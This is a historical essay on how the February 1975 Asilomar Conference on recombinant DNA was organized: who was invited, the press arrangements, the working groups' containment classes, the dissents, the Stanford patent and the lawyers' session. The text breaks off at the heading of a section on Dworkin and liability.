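# How the February 1975 Asilomar Conference on recombinant DNA was organized and run

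## Why the meeting was called and who was invited

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, on the California coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. In July 1974 eleven American researchers had publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and the conference had to decide whether that work could resume and with what precautions. On the last morning the participants agreed that most of it could. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the field, adopted their text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. As Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder*, people often hold the meeting up as an example of science regulating itself. This is one reason they still argue about the guest list fifty years later.

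### What the biologists were afraid of

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. By the end of 1972 this had become easy. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other ends it has cut. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the join. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, worked out this method with a colleague, Ronald Davis. The older method needed six enzymes, and hardly anyone outside Stanford could have managed it. Mertz recalls in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast that draws partly on recordings of the conference, that a bright high-school student might have done the two-enzyme version as a science project.

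To make enough copies of a joined piece of DNA to study, researchers attach it to a vector, a carrier that can enter a living cell and multiply there. The usual vectors were plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside a bacterium and can pass between bacteria, and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The usual cell was *Escherichia coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium. As the bacteria divide, they copy the foreign DNA along with their own, which biologists call cloning. The foreign DNA might come from another bacterium (a prokaryote, whose cell has no nucleus) or from a eukaryote (an organism whose cells have one, such as an animal, plant or fungus). In a shotgun experiment, researchers clone unsorted fragments of an organism's whole DNA, so they do not know beforehand what each bacterium will receive.

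Berg's group planned to use DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Mertz meant to clone it in *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped from the laboratory could carry the tumour-virus genes into someone and then spread to other people. Nobody had shown that SV40 causes cancer in humans, and the available information suggested no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had already received polio vaccine contaminated with it. But nobody could rule it out, and Berg later wrote that the group put off the experiments until it could be sure there was no risk.

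A more ordinary fear was that the work would spread drug resistance. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and cloned the result in *E. coli*. Plasmids move between bacteria, so a resistance gene placed in a harmless strain might later reach a dangerous one, leaving doctors with one fewer drug to treat it.

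Laboratories could reduce such risks in two ways. Physical containment uses equipment, rooms and procedures to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses hosts and vectors so weakened that they cannot survive or spread outside it. Physical containment was often poor at the time. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of the NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes biologists handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into cotton-plugged pipettes by mouth.

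### From a letter to a pause

Berg had already organized one meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists came, nearly all American. Berg chose them from names colleagues proposed, and nobody tried to invite the press.

The push for a second meeting came from the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a week-long research gathering in New Hampshire in June 1973. Boyer told the audience what he and Cohen had done. That afternoon two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, the body that advises the US government on science, to set up a committee. *Science* printed the request in September as a letter from Singer and Söll, which warned of hybrid plasmids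 or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". Singer suggested Berg to lead the committee.

Berg gathered six people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974: David Baltimore, James Watson, Daniel Nathans, Sherman Weissman, Norton Zinder and Richard Roblin. Singer could not come. Berg remembered Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments, and that is roughly what they did. Their letter, released at a press conference on 18 July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of work:

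- Type I: making new self-copying plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, which those strains did not already have.
- Type II: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

This soon became known as the moratorium, although the word does not appear in the letter. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers observed it universally. The letter also told them to think carefully before linking animal DNA to plasmids or phages, and asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee that would write guidelines. Finally, it called for an international meeting of involved scientists early in 1975. That request, made by scientists for a meeting of scientists who did this work, largely determined who would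 be at Asilomar.

At first, few people even within the field were included. Fredrickson, following the journalist John Lear, reports that Cohen asked to join the April group and that Berg turned him down because it was to consist of cancer researchers. Cohen then arrived at MIT a day late, learned that no plasmid specialist had attended, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter, and Boyer, Davis and another Stanford colleague, David Hogness, also signed, bringing the number of signatories from seven to eleven.

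### The committee, the money and the list

On 10 September 1974 the organizing committee met at MIT's cancer research centre. Its members at that point were Berg, Baltimore, Roblin, Singer, Weissman and Zinder. The chairmen of three working groups, who were to bring draft safety proposals to the conference, also attended. The committee first discussed foreign participation and added two European members, Sydney Brenner and Niels Jerne. Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, was also on the official British inquiry into the July letter. Jerne, the Danish director of the Basel Institute for Immunology, chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization. By the end of the day the group had a nearly complete programme for the three-and-a-half-day conference.

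*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the organizers' own account (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), says only that Jerne did not join the preparations and was unable to attend. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, calls the reasons unclear. Fredrickson names Weissman and Zinder as committee members in September, but his list of those who attended puts them among the ordinary American participants, and the report carries only five signatures (Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Roblin and Singer). Neither account explains the change.

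The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the conference. The NIH's National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation paid for its administration and for the travel and living costs of many participants, both American and foreign.

Berg and colleagues say that they limited attendance to get effective discussion and the "most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". They give three grounds for an invitation:

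- the chairmen of the scientific and discussion sessions had chosen the person;
- the person was doing recombinant DNA research, or thinking of doing it;
- the person was an expert with special knowledge of how to assess or handle the hazards.

Most people invited on the first two grounds were from the field or known to people in it. Others were invited mainly on the third ground, which covered only people with something to say about hazards. The organizers did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific bodies, though they told many of these organizations whom they had invited. The report attributes the invitations to the committee as a whole, but Fredrickson says more bluntly that Berg asked for suggestions and decided the final list himself.

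Sources differ slightly on how many people attended. Berg and colleagues give 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson lists 16 journalists by name. *Time*'s *Doomsday* gives 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters. On the recordings, Baltimore tells the opening session that there are about 86 American scientists, 53 foreign scientists and 16 members of the press, which also adds up to 155. The likeliest explanation is that the organizers later moved five people from the scientist counts to the media count, though no source identifies them. *Time*'s 134 is the sum of 83 and 51, so it probably counted the lawyers twice.

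### Reporters and tape recorders

The organizers admitted sixteen journalists, a large number for a scientific meeting in 1975, on the condition that none file a story until the conference was over. All accepted, including the reporters from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Nature* and *Rolling Stone*.

The committee had decided in September not to publish proceedings, because of the labour and time involved, and to keep an audio record for the archive instead. Any speaker could ask for the recorder to be switched off, though none did. But at the first session the reporters set up their own recorders, and Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* remembers "an immediate frozen moment of horror". After some discussion, the scientists let the reporters tape the sessions to help them write their stories, but forbade them to broadcast any of the recordings.

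Two sets of recordings are known to survive. The official set has seven reels. The organizers asked the Academy to keep them and forbid copying because they had promised participants that the tapes would serve only as an archive. Fredrickson later worked from the originals. The other set belonged to David Perlman of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The Science History Institute based its podcast on Perlman's tapes, so the public can now hear material that the 1975 rule was meant to keep from being broadcast.

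### What Baltimore told the room

Baltimore opened the conference on Monday morning. He explained how the meeting had come about and said that the participants had been invited for their expertise or their involvement in the science. They were to review the existing technology, decide which experiments people should and should not do, and work out what had to happen before an experiment began. For this purpose, he said, the hazards mattered more than the benefits or molecular biology for its own sake. On the last morning, the committee would present a summary statement for discussion and, it hoped, consensus. The statement was meant to "provide guidance to anybody in the world". He also asked speakers not to simplify for any laymen who might be listening.

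Baltimore then excluded some subjects from discussion, though accounts differ slightly on which. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, follows the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky in listing military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings, where questions of value and politics might overwhelm the technical discussion. Matthew Cobb, in the podcast, lists medical applications, commercial applications and biological weapons. The accounts agree on weapons, but it is less certain whether Baltimore explicitly mentioned commerce. This matters because of a patent application that hardly anyone in the room knew about.

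In his best-known remark, he warned that if the participants ended up split, "there is no one else to appeal to". Fredrickson puts this in the Monday opening, while the podcast plays it in its chapter on Wednesday. Monday looks more likely, because Fredrickson had heard the Academy's tapes and the podcast is imprecise about days elsewhere. It also moves an exchange between Singer and Watson to Wednesday, while Fredrickson, relying on the *Rolling Stone* reporter's book, places it on Tuesday.

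### Was the circle too small?

On Wednesday morning, a protest letter circulated in the hall. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues had written *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* on behalf of a group within Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists. The signers were biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, so they understood the work. They said that the molecular biology community was not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. They compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

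One signer, Jonathan Beckwith, was offered a place but declined because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop altogether. His Harvard team had isolated the first gene in 1969 and then warned the press about where such work might lead. He was not on the original list and got the offer only when Pollack gave up his own place and suggested him. Ethan Signer of MIT, who had also signed, came close to being invited. According to Yi, one of the working-group chairmen asked him about the risks of mixing eukaryotic and bacterial DNA. Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and about who controls the direction of research, and no invitation followed, which was probably deliberate.

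Science for the People's later article *Gene Implantation* overstated things somewhat when it complained that the organizers had invited essentially nobody but research directors. The participant list in Fredrickson's appendix includes at least three people whose jobs at the NIH or the National Cancer Institute were in biohazard or environmental safety, four lawyers, and employees of Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle. But nobody on the list is from a trade union or an environmental organization, and nobody is listed as a technician, although technicians would have been among the first people exposed if something went wrong. Mertz, whose plan had set off the argument, is not on it either.

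Some participants also criticized the selection on scientific grounds. Ephraim Anderson, who ran Britain's reference laboratory for gut bacteria, said three months later that hardly anyone present had ever handled dangerous germs, and called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The list includes several specialists in infectious disease, but they were a small minority. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris thought the meeting lacked "ecologists with a global point of view". These complaints are harder to dismiss than the political ones, because the conference was supposed to judge whether altered bacteria could survive and spread outside a laboratory, which is a question for people who study infection and ecology.

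According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky criticized the choice of participants, the limits on what they could discuss, the absence of the public and the handling of dissent. Krimsky suggested that the organizers could have asked medical bodies in infectious disease and immunology for nominations, put out an open call for papers, and approached environmental and occupational-health groups. He admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues. That risk was probably a serious concern for Berg, who had three and a half days and a moratorium that nobody could enforce.

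Other critics focus more on the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, in an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, calls the conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. On this view, Berg and the committee had to keep out military, industrial and medical applications because those questions would have upset the plan. The dates are consistent with an earlier decision, since the July 1974 letter had already asked the NIH for a committee to write guidelines, and that committee first met the day after the conference ended. But the dates do not show that this is why the organizers narrowed the agenda. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the lasting product of Asilomar was its approach, in which scientists govern themselves, more than any particular rule. If so, who was invited and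 what they could discuss matters more than the containment levels they agreed on. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the others, was also absent.

In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter asking for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their cloning method. Niels Reimers of Stanford's technology licensing office had read McElheny's May 1974 article in the *New York Times* about bacteria that might one day make insulin. Cohen was reluctant at first, but Reimers persuaded him that the university should not leave the profits to industry.

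Stanford's attorney asked the co-authors on the original papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Two of them, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Yi has traced the letters that followed. Morrow wrote to Berg about it on 23 January 1975, a month before the conference. By 10 February, Stanford staff and biochemists had met in Berg's office to discuss whether to hand the invention to an outside body, drop the patent, or carry on. They worried about how it would look for the university to claim the method while its own scientists were telling everyone else to slow down. Cohen told the attorney that he would not gain personally from the patent.

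At least five people at Asilomar knew about the patent application: Berg, Cohen, Boyer, Morrow and Helling. Most of the others did not. Helling asked Cohen about it during the meeting, and by Helling's account Cohen refused to discuss it. Cobb thinks the whole conference would have collapsed if one of the journalists had found out. That is a guess, and the embargo would have held back any story during the week. Still, Cohen sat on the working group that proposed rules for plasmids, and most of the people debating those rules could not take his interest into account because they did not know about it.

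Decades later, Berg responded to the complaint about the agenda. He said the wider questions had been left out deliberately, partly because there was too little time and partly because it was premature to discuss applications that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". The urgent matter in 1975 was public health and safety. These seem fair reasons for postponing discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings, but weaker ones for leaving out commerce, since Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the conference opened and Berg knew about it.

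## The working-group reports and the first three days

The organizing committee left most of the scientific content to small panels of specialists. It divided the programme into five subjects: the ecology of plasmids and gut bacteria, the use of plasmids for cloning, animal viruses, eukaryote DNA, and ethics and law. For each subject, a chairman assembled a group of four to six people, who chose the speakers, ran the discussion and drafted a working paper with recommendations. The two plasmid groups later merged, so the conference received three scientific reports. Berg and colleagues write that they wanted the experts in each field to choose what was most relevant to the science and its hazards.

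This meant that people would be proposing rules for their own experiments. Each group at the conference, though, suspected that strangers would end up restricting its work. Fredrickson describes these groups as subcultures with their own techniques and jargon: virologists, plasmid researchers, specialists in a phage called lambda, and biologists who studied eukaryote cells.

Lectures took up most of Monday. Two of the speakers had reacted to the July 1974 letter in opposite ways. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had sent its signers a 16-page memorandum and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. In it he promised to stop his own Type I experiments, argued for tighter restrictions and described conditions under which *E. coli* might become dangerous. Ephraim Anderson, the British specialist in gut bacteria, took offence at the letter. *Nature* had dropped a word when printing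 it, which made it look like a ban on research he had done for years. He wrote to the journal that he wished the Americans had put things "less pompously". Anderson became the harshest critic of the plasmid group, which Curtiss had joined.

### Novick's six classes

On Tuesday morning Richard Novick, a microbiologist at the Public Health Research Institute in New York, presented the plasmid and phage report. The other members of his group were Curtiss, Stanley Cohen, Royston Clowes and Stanley Falkow, a bacteriologist with a medical background. The group's *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms* sorted experiments into six classes of increasing hazard.

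The group first asked whether the organisms involved already exchange genes in nature. If so, the experiment usually went into Class I or II. Classes III to V were mainly for combinations that do not ordinarily occur. For these, the group paid close attention to how well the researcher knew the DNA, because a purified, well-studied gene is easier to judge than a random assortment of fragments. The group also warned that disease was only the most obvious danger. A change in a bacterium's metabolism, or in its ability to adapt to new surroundings, might be harder to assess and just as harmful.

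Each class came with its own precautions:

- Class I: ordinary sterile technique.
- Class II: the rules of a clinical laboratory, such as lab coats and no eating, with cotton-plugged pipettes still acceptable.
- Class III: no pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, and measures against airborne droplets.
- Class IV: a partly enclosed cabinet with filtered exhaust air, and separate rooms or hoods for centrifuges and blenders.
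- Class V: a sealed room with a fully enclosed cabinet, where workers shower and change their clothes. One example was cloning unknown genes from the plague or anthrax bacterium in *E. coli*.
- Class VI: experiments that nobody should do for now under any conditions, such as giving *E. coli* the genes for botulinum toxin.

Fredrickson calls the group's conclusions "most conservative", and the amount of information seems to have overwhelmed the audience. Yet the group concluded that most experiments could go ahead in suitable facilities, and only Class VI amounted to a ban. It was also fairly relaxed about enforcement. Every institution would set up a committee to review proposals, but the committee could only advise. The scientist in charge would have final responsibility, and anyone who ignored the committee's advice would need supporting evidence from outside the institution. Proposals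 and reviews would go into a public file and accompany grant applications. For the rest of enforcement, the group relied on scientific integrity and pressure from colleagues.

This did not reassure Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate, who rose to say he feared the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". He had some reason to worry, because a numbered list of classes is easy for officials to copy. The NIH's advisory committee later used the report as a template, though for guidelines rather than a law.

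Anderson then asked for a show of hands from panel members who had experience of handling and disposing of organisms that could cause epidemics. The members admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably all had too little. Anderson went on to criticize the report's grammar. Fredrickson takes these details from the book Michael Rogers wrote after covering the conference for *Rolling Stone*.

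Next James Watson called for an end to the moratorium, without the categorical restrictions that Novick's group wanted. Watson had signed the July letter, and at the 1973 meeting he had objected when a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. Maxine Singer immediately stood and asked what had changed in the last six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to start, but Fredrickson records no reply.

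### Brenner's alternative

Sydney Brenner spoke shortly afterwards and asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work, even with bacterial DNA alone, could be done with "absolutely no hazard". After a pause, he told them they had not come "to decide what's to be done in America next week". That afternoon he led a session on biological containment.

The discussion so far had been mainly about physical containment, which works only as long as everyone follows the rules. Its stricter forms also need rooms that few institutions had in 1975. If the organism dies once it leaves the laboratory, a spill or carelessness matters much less. Cautious participants could see such an organism as a second barrier, and those who wanted to get back to work could see it as a possible way to do so without waiting for a sealed room.

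Others had suggested the idea before Brenner. In their 1971 telephone call, Robert Pollack had advised Berg to use "a phage that doesn't grow in a bug that grows in your gut", and Novick's group had also asked for safer hosts and vectors. Brenner probably contributed most by making biologists want to build them.

Some of the lambda specialists thought that Novick's group had dwelt too much on crippled plasmids. They worked late on Tuesday night and by morning had designed a safer phage vector on paper. Berg and colleagues mention several such unscheduled workshops, which participants held in their free time to plan safer plasmids, phages and bacterial hosts. The organizers later took the nearly unanimous acceptance of the conference's recommendations as a sign that these sessions had been useful, though they had an interest in thinking so. Better evidence that the idea of safer vectors and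 hosts changed minds is that the animal-virus group rewrote its position overnight.

### The virus report and Andrew Lewis's dissent

Aaron Shatkin's group arrived on Sunday evening without realizing that the organizers expected a finished report, so its members met after dinner and wrote one. Shatkin, of the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, presented it on Tuesday at the end of a long block of virology.

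Besides Shatkin and Andrew Lewis, the group consisted of Michael Bishop, David Jackson, Daniel Nathans, Bernard Roizman, Joe Sambrook and Duard Walker. Jackson had worked on Berg's original SV40 project. In *Preparation and Use of Recombinant Molecules Involving Animal Virus Genomes*, Bishop, Jackson and colleagues (1975) accepted that the hazards were hard to assess and "may be real". They also agreed that safer vectors were needed, but did not think the work had to wait for them.

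Instead they proposed to borrow the National Cancer Institute's three-level safety standards for tumour viruses. Nearly all experiments that put animal-virus DNA into a vector would follow the rules for moderate-risk viruses. Experiments with purified pieces of DNA that researchers had shown to play no part in disease could follow the low-risk rules, and those with DNA from smallpox, Lassa virus and similar agents would follow the high-risk rules. The group applied its recommendations to mammalian DNA as well, because ordinary cells probably contain sequences similar to viral genes, including genes linked to cancer.

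The proposal was much shorter than Novick's but stricter on enforcement. Local committees would have to approve the facilities and practices, and certify in writing to the funding agency that the work would follow the guidelines. The report still seems to have disappointed some of the people who thought viruses were the greater danger. Anyone who did not work with viruses may have worried less about an epidemic started by a gut bacterium than about a tumour virus spreading cancer.

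Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, refused to sign and attached a page of his own. He thought the risks of widespread use "exceed the rewards from the information to be obtained", at least while so little was known. He also cited disagreement among scientists and growing public concern. He proposed that researchers first develop and test vectors that were safe in theory. Laboratories equipped for moderate-risk organisms could then begin with apparently harmless stretches of DNA from low- or moderate-risk viruses, checking for hazards as they went. More detailed studies would come later.

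Lewis had been through a similar argument before. In August 1971 he gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about hybrids of SV40 and an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes respiratory infections. Most such hybrids cannot reproduce on their own, but his could. Watson, the laboratory's director, complained to him that he had not shared samples and listed ways to force him to. Lewis sent samples the following month, but he pressed the NIH to require recipients to sign a memorandum acknowledging the hazards and agreeing to precautions. The NIH eventually adopted the idea, but a number of the researchers broke the agreement. This may help explain why, in 1975, he wanted a safe vector before he would rely on other people's good practice.

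On Wednesday the virus group issued an addendum, citing "further discussions and additional information obtained during the conference". The group now divided the experiments into two kinds.

The group considered physical containment enough for experiments that used an animal virus to carry DNA into animal cells, provided that the virus was low-risk and the laboratory followed the moderate-risk rules. It gave four reasons. Virus particles that carry joined viral and mammalian DNA already occur naturally. The vectors would probably need a helper virus to multiply. An infected person's immune system would probably respond to the virus's coat protein. The precautions were already stricter than those for the unmodified viruses.

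Putting DNA from animal viruses or from eukaryotes into bacteria was different, because it moved genes into a new type of host. The group wanted both physical and biological barriers for this work, and said that it should proceed "only with vectors that are considered to be safe". The group said it lacked the expertise to judge which vectors were safe and suggested that another panel do so. It also saw no reason to use highly dangerous viruses in such experiments for the time being.

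All eight members signed, including Lewis. He had won his main point for work in bacteria, but did not get his slow sequence of steps or any requirement for new vectors in animal cells. Fredrickson describes him as the "dove" who most steadfastly kept to his convictions against a popular tide. That description is fair for Tuesday, but by Wednesday his seven colleagues had changed their positions more than he had.

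The addendum also exposed a disagreement about timing. Novick's group, which included Cohen, wanted safer hosts and vectors as soon as possible but thought most experiments could go ahead in the meantime with suitable physical containment. The virus group now wanted work that put animal or viral DNA into bacteria to wait. Nobody knew how long the wait would be. The lambda specialists had only drawn their phage, and someone still had to build it, test it and persuade a panel that did not yet exist to approve it. Existing plasmids, including the one Cohen and Boyer had used in 1973, would have needed that panel's approval too. So biological containment could work as a compromise only if the new vectors arrived fairly soon, since otherwise it would have extended the moratorium on these experiments.

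### Brown's group and the shotgun experiments

Donald Brown, an embryologist at the Carnegie Institution, presented the report on eukaryote DNA after lunch on Wednesday. His group included Brenner, Robert Burris, Dana Carroll, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Kenneth Murray and Raymond Valentine. According to Fredrickson, they described three ways in which cloned eukaryote DNA could do harm:

- a gene could work inside the bacterium and make something poisonous;
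- the DNA could make the bacterium more virulent, or able to live in new places;
- the DNA could get into a plant or animal and alter its cells, whether by joining the organism's own DNA, by multiplying or by being active there.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists *E. coli* with genes for breaking down cellulose, the main material of plant cell walls, as an example of a bacterium with new abilities. Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how unnatural these combinations were. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains that biologists still disagreed about whether prokaryotes and eukaryotes exchange genes in nature. If they did, combining their genes in the laboratory would be less of a departure from nature and would look less risky.

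Brown's group defined three main levels of hazard, with subclasses, and attached a complicated set of containment conditions to them. It put all shotgun experiments, which had no particular gene to judge, in the highest class. The group was especially wary of mammalian DNA, which it thought more likely to contain something that could cause disease in humans.

Many researchers were dismayed because they would now have to compete for a few high-containment laboratories. The rules were also likely to affect some of the people who wrote them. Hogness and Davis already had unpublished work on joining fruit-fly DNA to plasmids and phages, ready for insertion into *E. coli*. The specialists therefore don't seem to have gone easy on themselves. But Fredrickson calls the way the group matched containment to hazard arbitrary, and participants argued about the classification until the last hour of the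 conference.

Better data would have helped, but they could come only from the experiments that the group wanted to restrict. One fear was that an animal gene might make a poison inside a bacterium. By 1974 researchers had put toad DNA into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria made RNA from it, the first step in using a gene. The next step is to make a protein from the RNA. Some biologists suspected that *E. coli* would copy animal genes indefinitely without ever making their proteins, and nobody yet understood how differently bacteria and eukaryotes handle their genes. The direct way to find out was to clone more animal genes in bacteria and look for the proteins. Kourilsky later asked how anyone could have determined the reality "without taking a minimum of risk".

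This problem affected some questions more than others. Researchers could find out whether ordinary *E. coli* K-12 survives in the human gut, or passes plasmids to other bacteria there, without cloning any foreign DNA. The virus group's Sunday-night draft had asked for this kind of information on plasmids in the gut. The man who had embarrassed Novick's panel could already provide some of it at the conference.

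### Anderson's complaint and the evidence on K-12

Anderson had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection before he turned to plasmids, and the conference did not soften his view. In the May interview where he called the participants innocents abroad, he also said the hazards they had discussed were "not even known to exist". In 1990 he said he had not meant to be unkind, but he still thought the shortage of infectious-disease experience had seriously hampered the conference.

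Peterson quotes a similar remark from 1975 by Norton Zinder, one of the July signers, that most of the early researchers had "very little microbiological training" and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Grace concludes that judging the risks often required knowledge of virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease that the participants probably lacked. This seems too harsh about virology, which took up much of Tuesday, but it is fair about epidemiology. Even Novick's group partly agreed with its critic. The group's main recommendation on containment was that everyone planning such research should be trained in microbiology, since a bacterium is not simply a "warm body" to house a piece of DNA.

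Still, the conference did hear from people who knew about gut bacteria. K-12 came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. According to Peterson, scientists generally believed it could no longer live outside the laboratory, but microbiologists worried that a genetically enhanced K-12 might come into contact with the strains that live in people. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented evidence that the risk of K-12 passing plasmids to other gut bacteria was low. Smith had studied how long K-12 survives in the human gut after someone swallows it, and Anderson both its survival and its transfer of a plasmid there. Their papers appeared in *Nature* that June.

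For years afterwards, critics said that the conference had failed to consider how unlikely K-12 was to turn into a dangerous pathogen. Fredrickson replies that Novick's group had included such calculations in its report, but that the debate moved too fast for people to think about them properly. This seems right, and it makes Anderson's complaint look only partly justified. The meeting had the evidence, some of it supplied by Anderson himself, but too few people there could see at once how much it mattered. Making his point with a show of hands and remarks about grammar probably did not help.

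More specialists in infection would probably have pushed the conference towards looser rules for plasmid work, but it is less clear that they could have settled much else. Anderson and Smith's evidence was about K-12 as it already existed, whereas Brown's group was worried about what K-12 might become with an unknown gene inside it. The evidence also could not show whether tumour-virus DNA in a gut bacterium would be harmful. Grace cites Bernard Davis, who is not on the participant list, for the more general argument that natural selection should work against newly made organisms, so they would pose little danger to the public. That is plausible, but in 1975 nobody had tested it on the organisms in question. Biologists did not stop treating the conversion of K-12 into an epidemic pathogen as a serious hazard until 1977, after participants at a meeting in Falmouth went through reasoning much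 like that in Novick's report.

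## The lawyers' session on regulation and liability

Ethics and law, the last of the organizers' five subjects, took up very little of the week. Harold Green spoke on Monday afternoon. Three other lawyers had 20 minutes each on Wednesday evening, and then all four answered questions. One of them, Roger Dworkin, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that when someone in the audience raised a policy question at any other time, the chair ignored it or put it off until Wednesday night. The only policy point speakers made was that they had to avoid outside control, and they made it repeatedly.

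On Monday morning, Paul Berg had explained why lawyers were coming. He said that the signers of the July letter had not foreseen how it would affect other scientists, and that the organizers had no experience of bringing a meeting like this to a decision. Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer and vice president of a bioethics institute now called the Hastings Center, had therefore arranged a panel for the third day. He was married to Maxine Singer, a member of the organizing committee. Berg had known the couple for years, and according to Fredrickson, he had dinner at their house in 1970 with Leon Kass, who soon afterwards published a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology.

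The Science History Institute credits Maxine Singer with the idea of inviting lawyers, and her husband Daniel, a lawyer himself, with choosing the other three. His role in choosing Dworkin seems to have been only partial. Grace quotes Sheldon Krimsky's finding that Dworkin heard about the conference and asked Berg for a chance to speak, and Dworkin thanks both Berg and Daniel Singer for getting him in. Green had closer ties to Daniel Singer. He taught law at George Washington University, but he was also a trustee of Daniel Singer's institute, and the participant list places him at Singer's law firm.

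Sources also differ on where Dworkin worked. Fredrickson's participant list places him in "biomedical history" at the University of Washington's medical school, but Fredrickson's main text describes him as a law professor at Indiana University. The National Academy of Sciences' *Program International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) and Dworkin's own article also give Indiana, which is almost certainly right. The Washington entry might refer to a visiting post, but there is no evidence of one in the sources.

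### Green's forecast

Green spoke after lunch on Monday. He praised the scientists highly and said the moratorium and the conference would be a moral precedent and a model for dealing with such problems. Participants asked him who should be responsible for the risks and how to decide which experiments should go ahead. He answered that the government would ultimately determine public policy. To console them, he added that all institutions are imperfect and government is the most imperfect.

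Green's account of who would eventually make the rules can't have been welcome to people who kept telling one another to avoid outside control, but Fredrickson records no alarm. Green does not seem to have told them what might happen to them personally if an experiment went wrong.

### Singer and Capron on Wednesday evening

Daniel Singer opened the evening session gently, calling the moratorium an act of unusual public responsibility. He reminded the scientists that the benefits and risks of their work were social as well as scientific, and that the public would need a voice in the decisions because it paid for the experiments.

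Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania was less gentle, and he says the Singers asked him to be. He told the Science History Institute that they took him aside around dinnertime on Tuesday and said the lawyers would need to shake things up if people were to take seriously the reason they were there. Capron had been getting the same impression, because after each session he saw scientists queue at the conference centre's only payphone to tell colleagues at home about the experiments they had just heard described. His account of the Singers' request comes from an interview about fifty years later, but it fits what he said that night.

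The printed programme has Dworkin speaking before Capron, but Dworkin and Fredrickson both put Capron first. Capron asked why the participants had spent so much time on sessions that seemed far from their task. He called this "counter-phobic behavior", which means coping with a fear by plunging into the thing one is afraid of. People had talked all week about weighing risks against benefits. Capron argued that a biologist may be able to estimate how likely a bacterium is to escape, but that biology cannot determine how bad that would be for society, or how much danger other people should bear for the sake of research. He said that defining an acceptable level of risk is an ethical judgement, and that the people in the room were "not competent" to set the ratio of risk to benefit.

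Taken strictly, this would have ruled out most of Thursday's business, because the working groups had matched precautions to experiments, which requires deciding how much risk is tolerable. Capron didn't go that far. He said that the law has traditionally let expert groups regulate themselves, but that some groups had used the opportunity badly, with disastrous results. He warned that any appearance of self-interest would use up the respect and goodwill that scientists enjoyed. He did not know about Stanford's patent application, which made his warning more relevant.

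He also answered people who had invoked academic freedom to defend the research: "Freedom of thought does not encompass freedom to cause physical injury to others." This was a good answer to anyone who thought science should have no limits, but it didn't help much in deciding what the limits should be, because nobody knew whether these experiments would injure anyone.

Capron ended by saying he hoped the scientists would accept that some regulation was necessary, that it might restrict their work, and that the public and government would insist on having a say. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he recalls the lawyers also warning that if scientists did not take the lead, others who knew less and cared less about the research would step in.

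### Dworkin on liability

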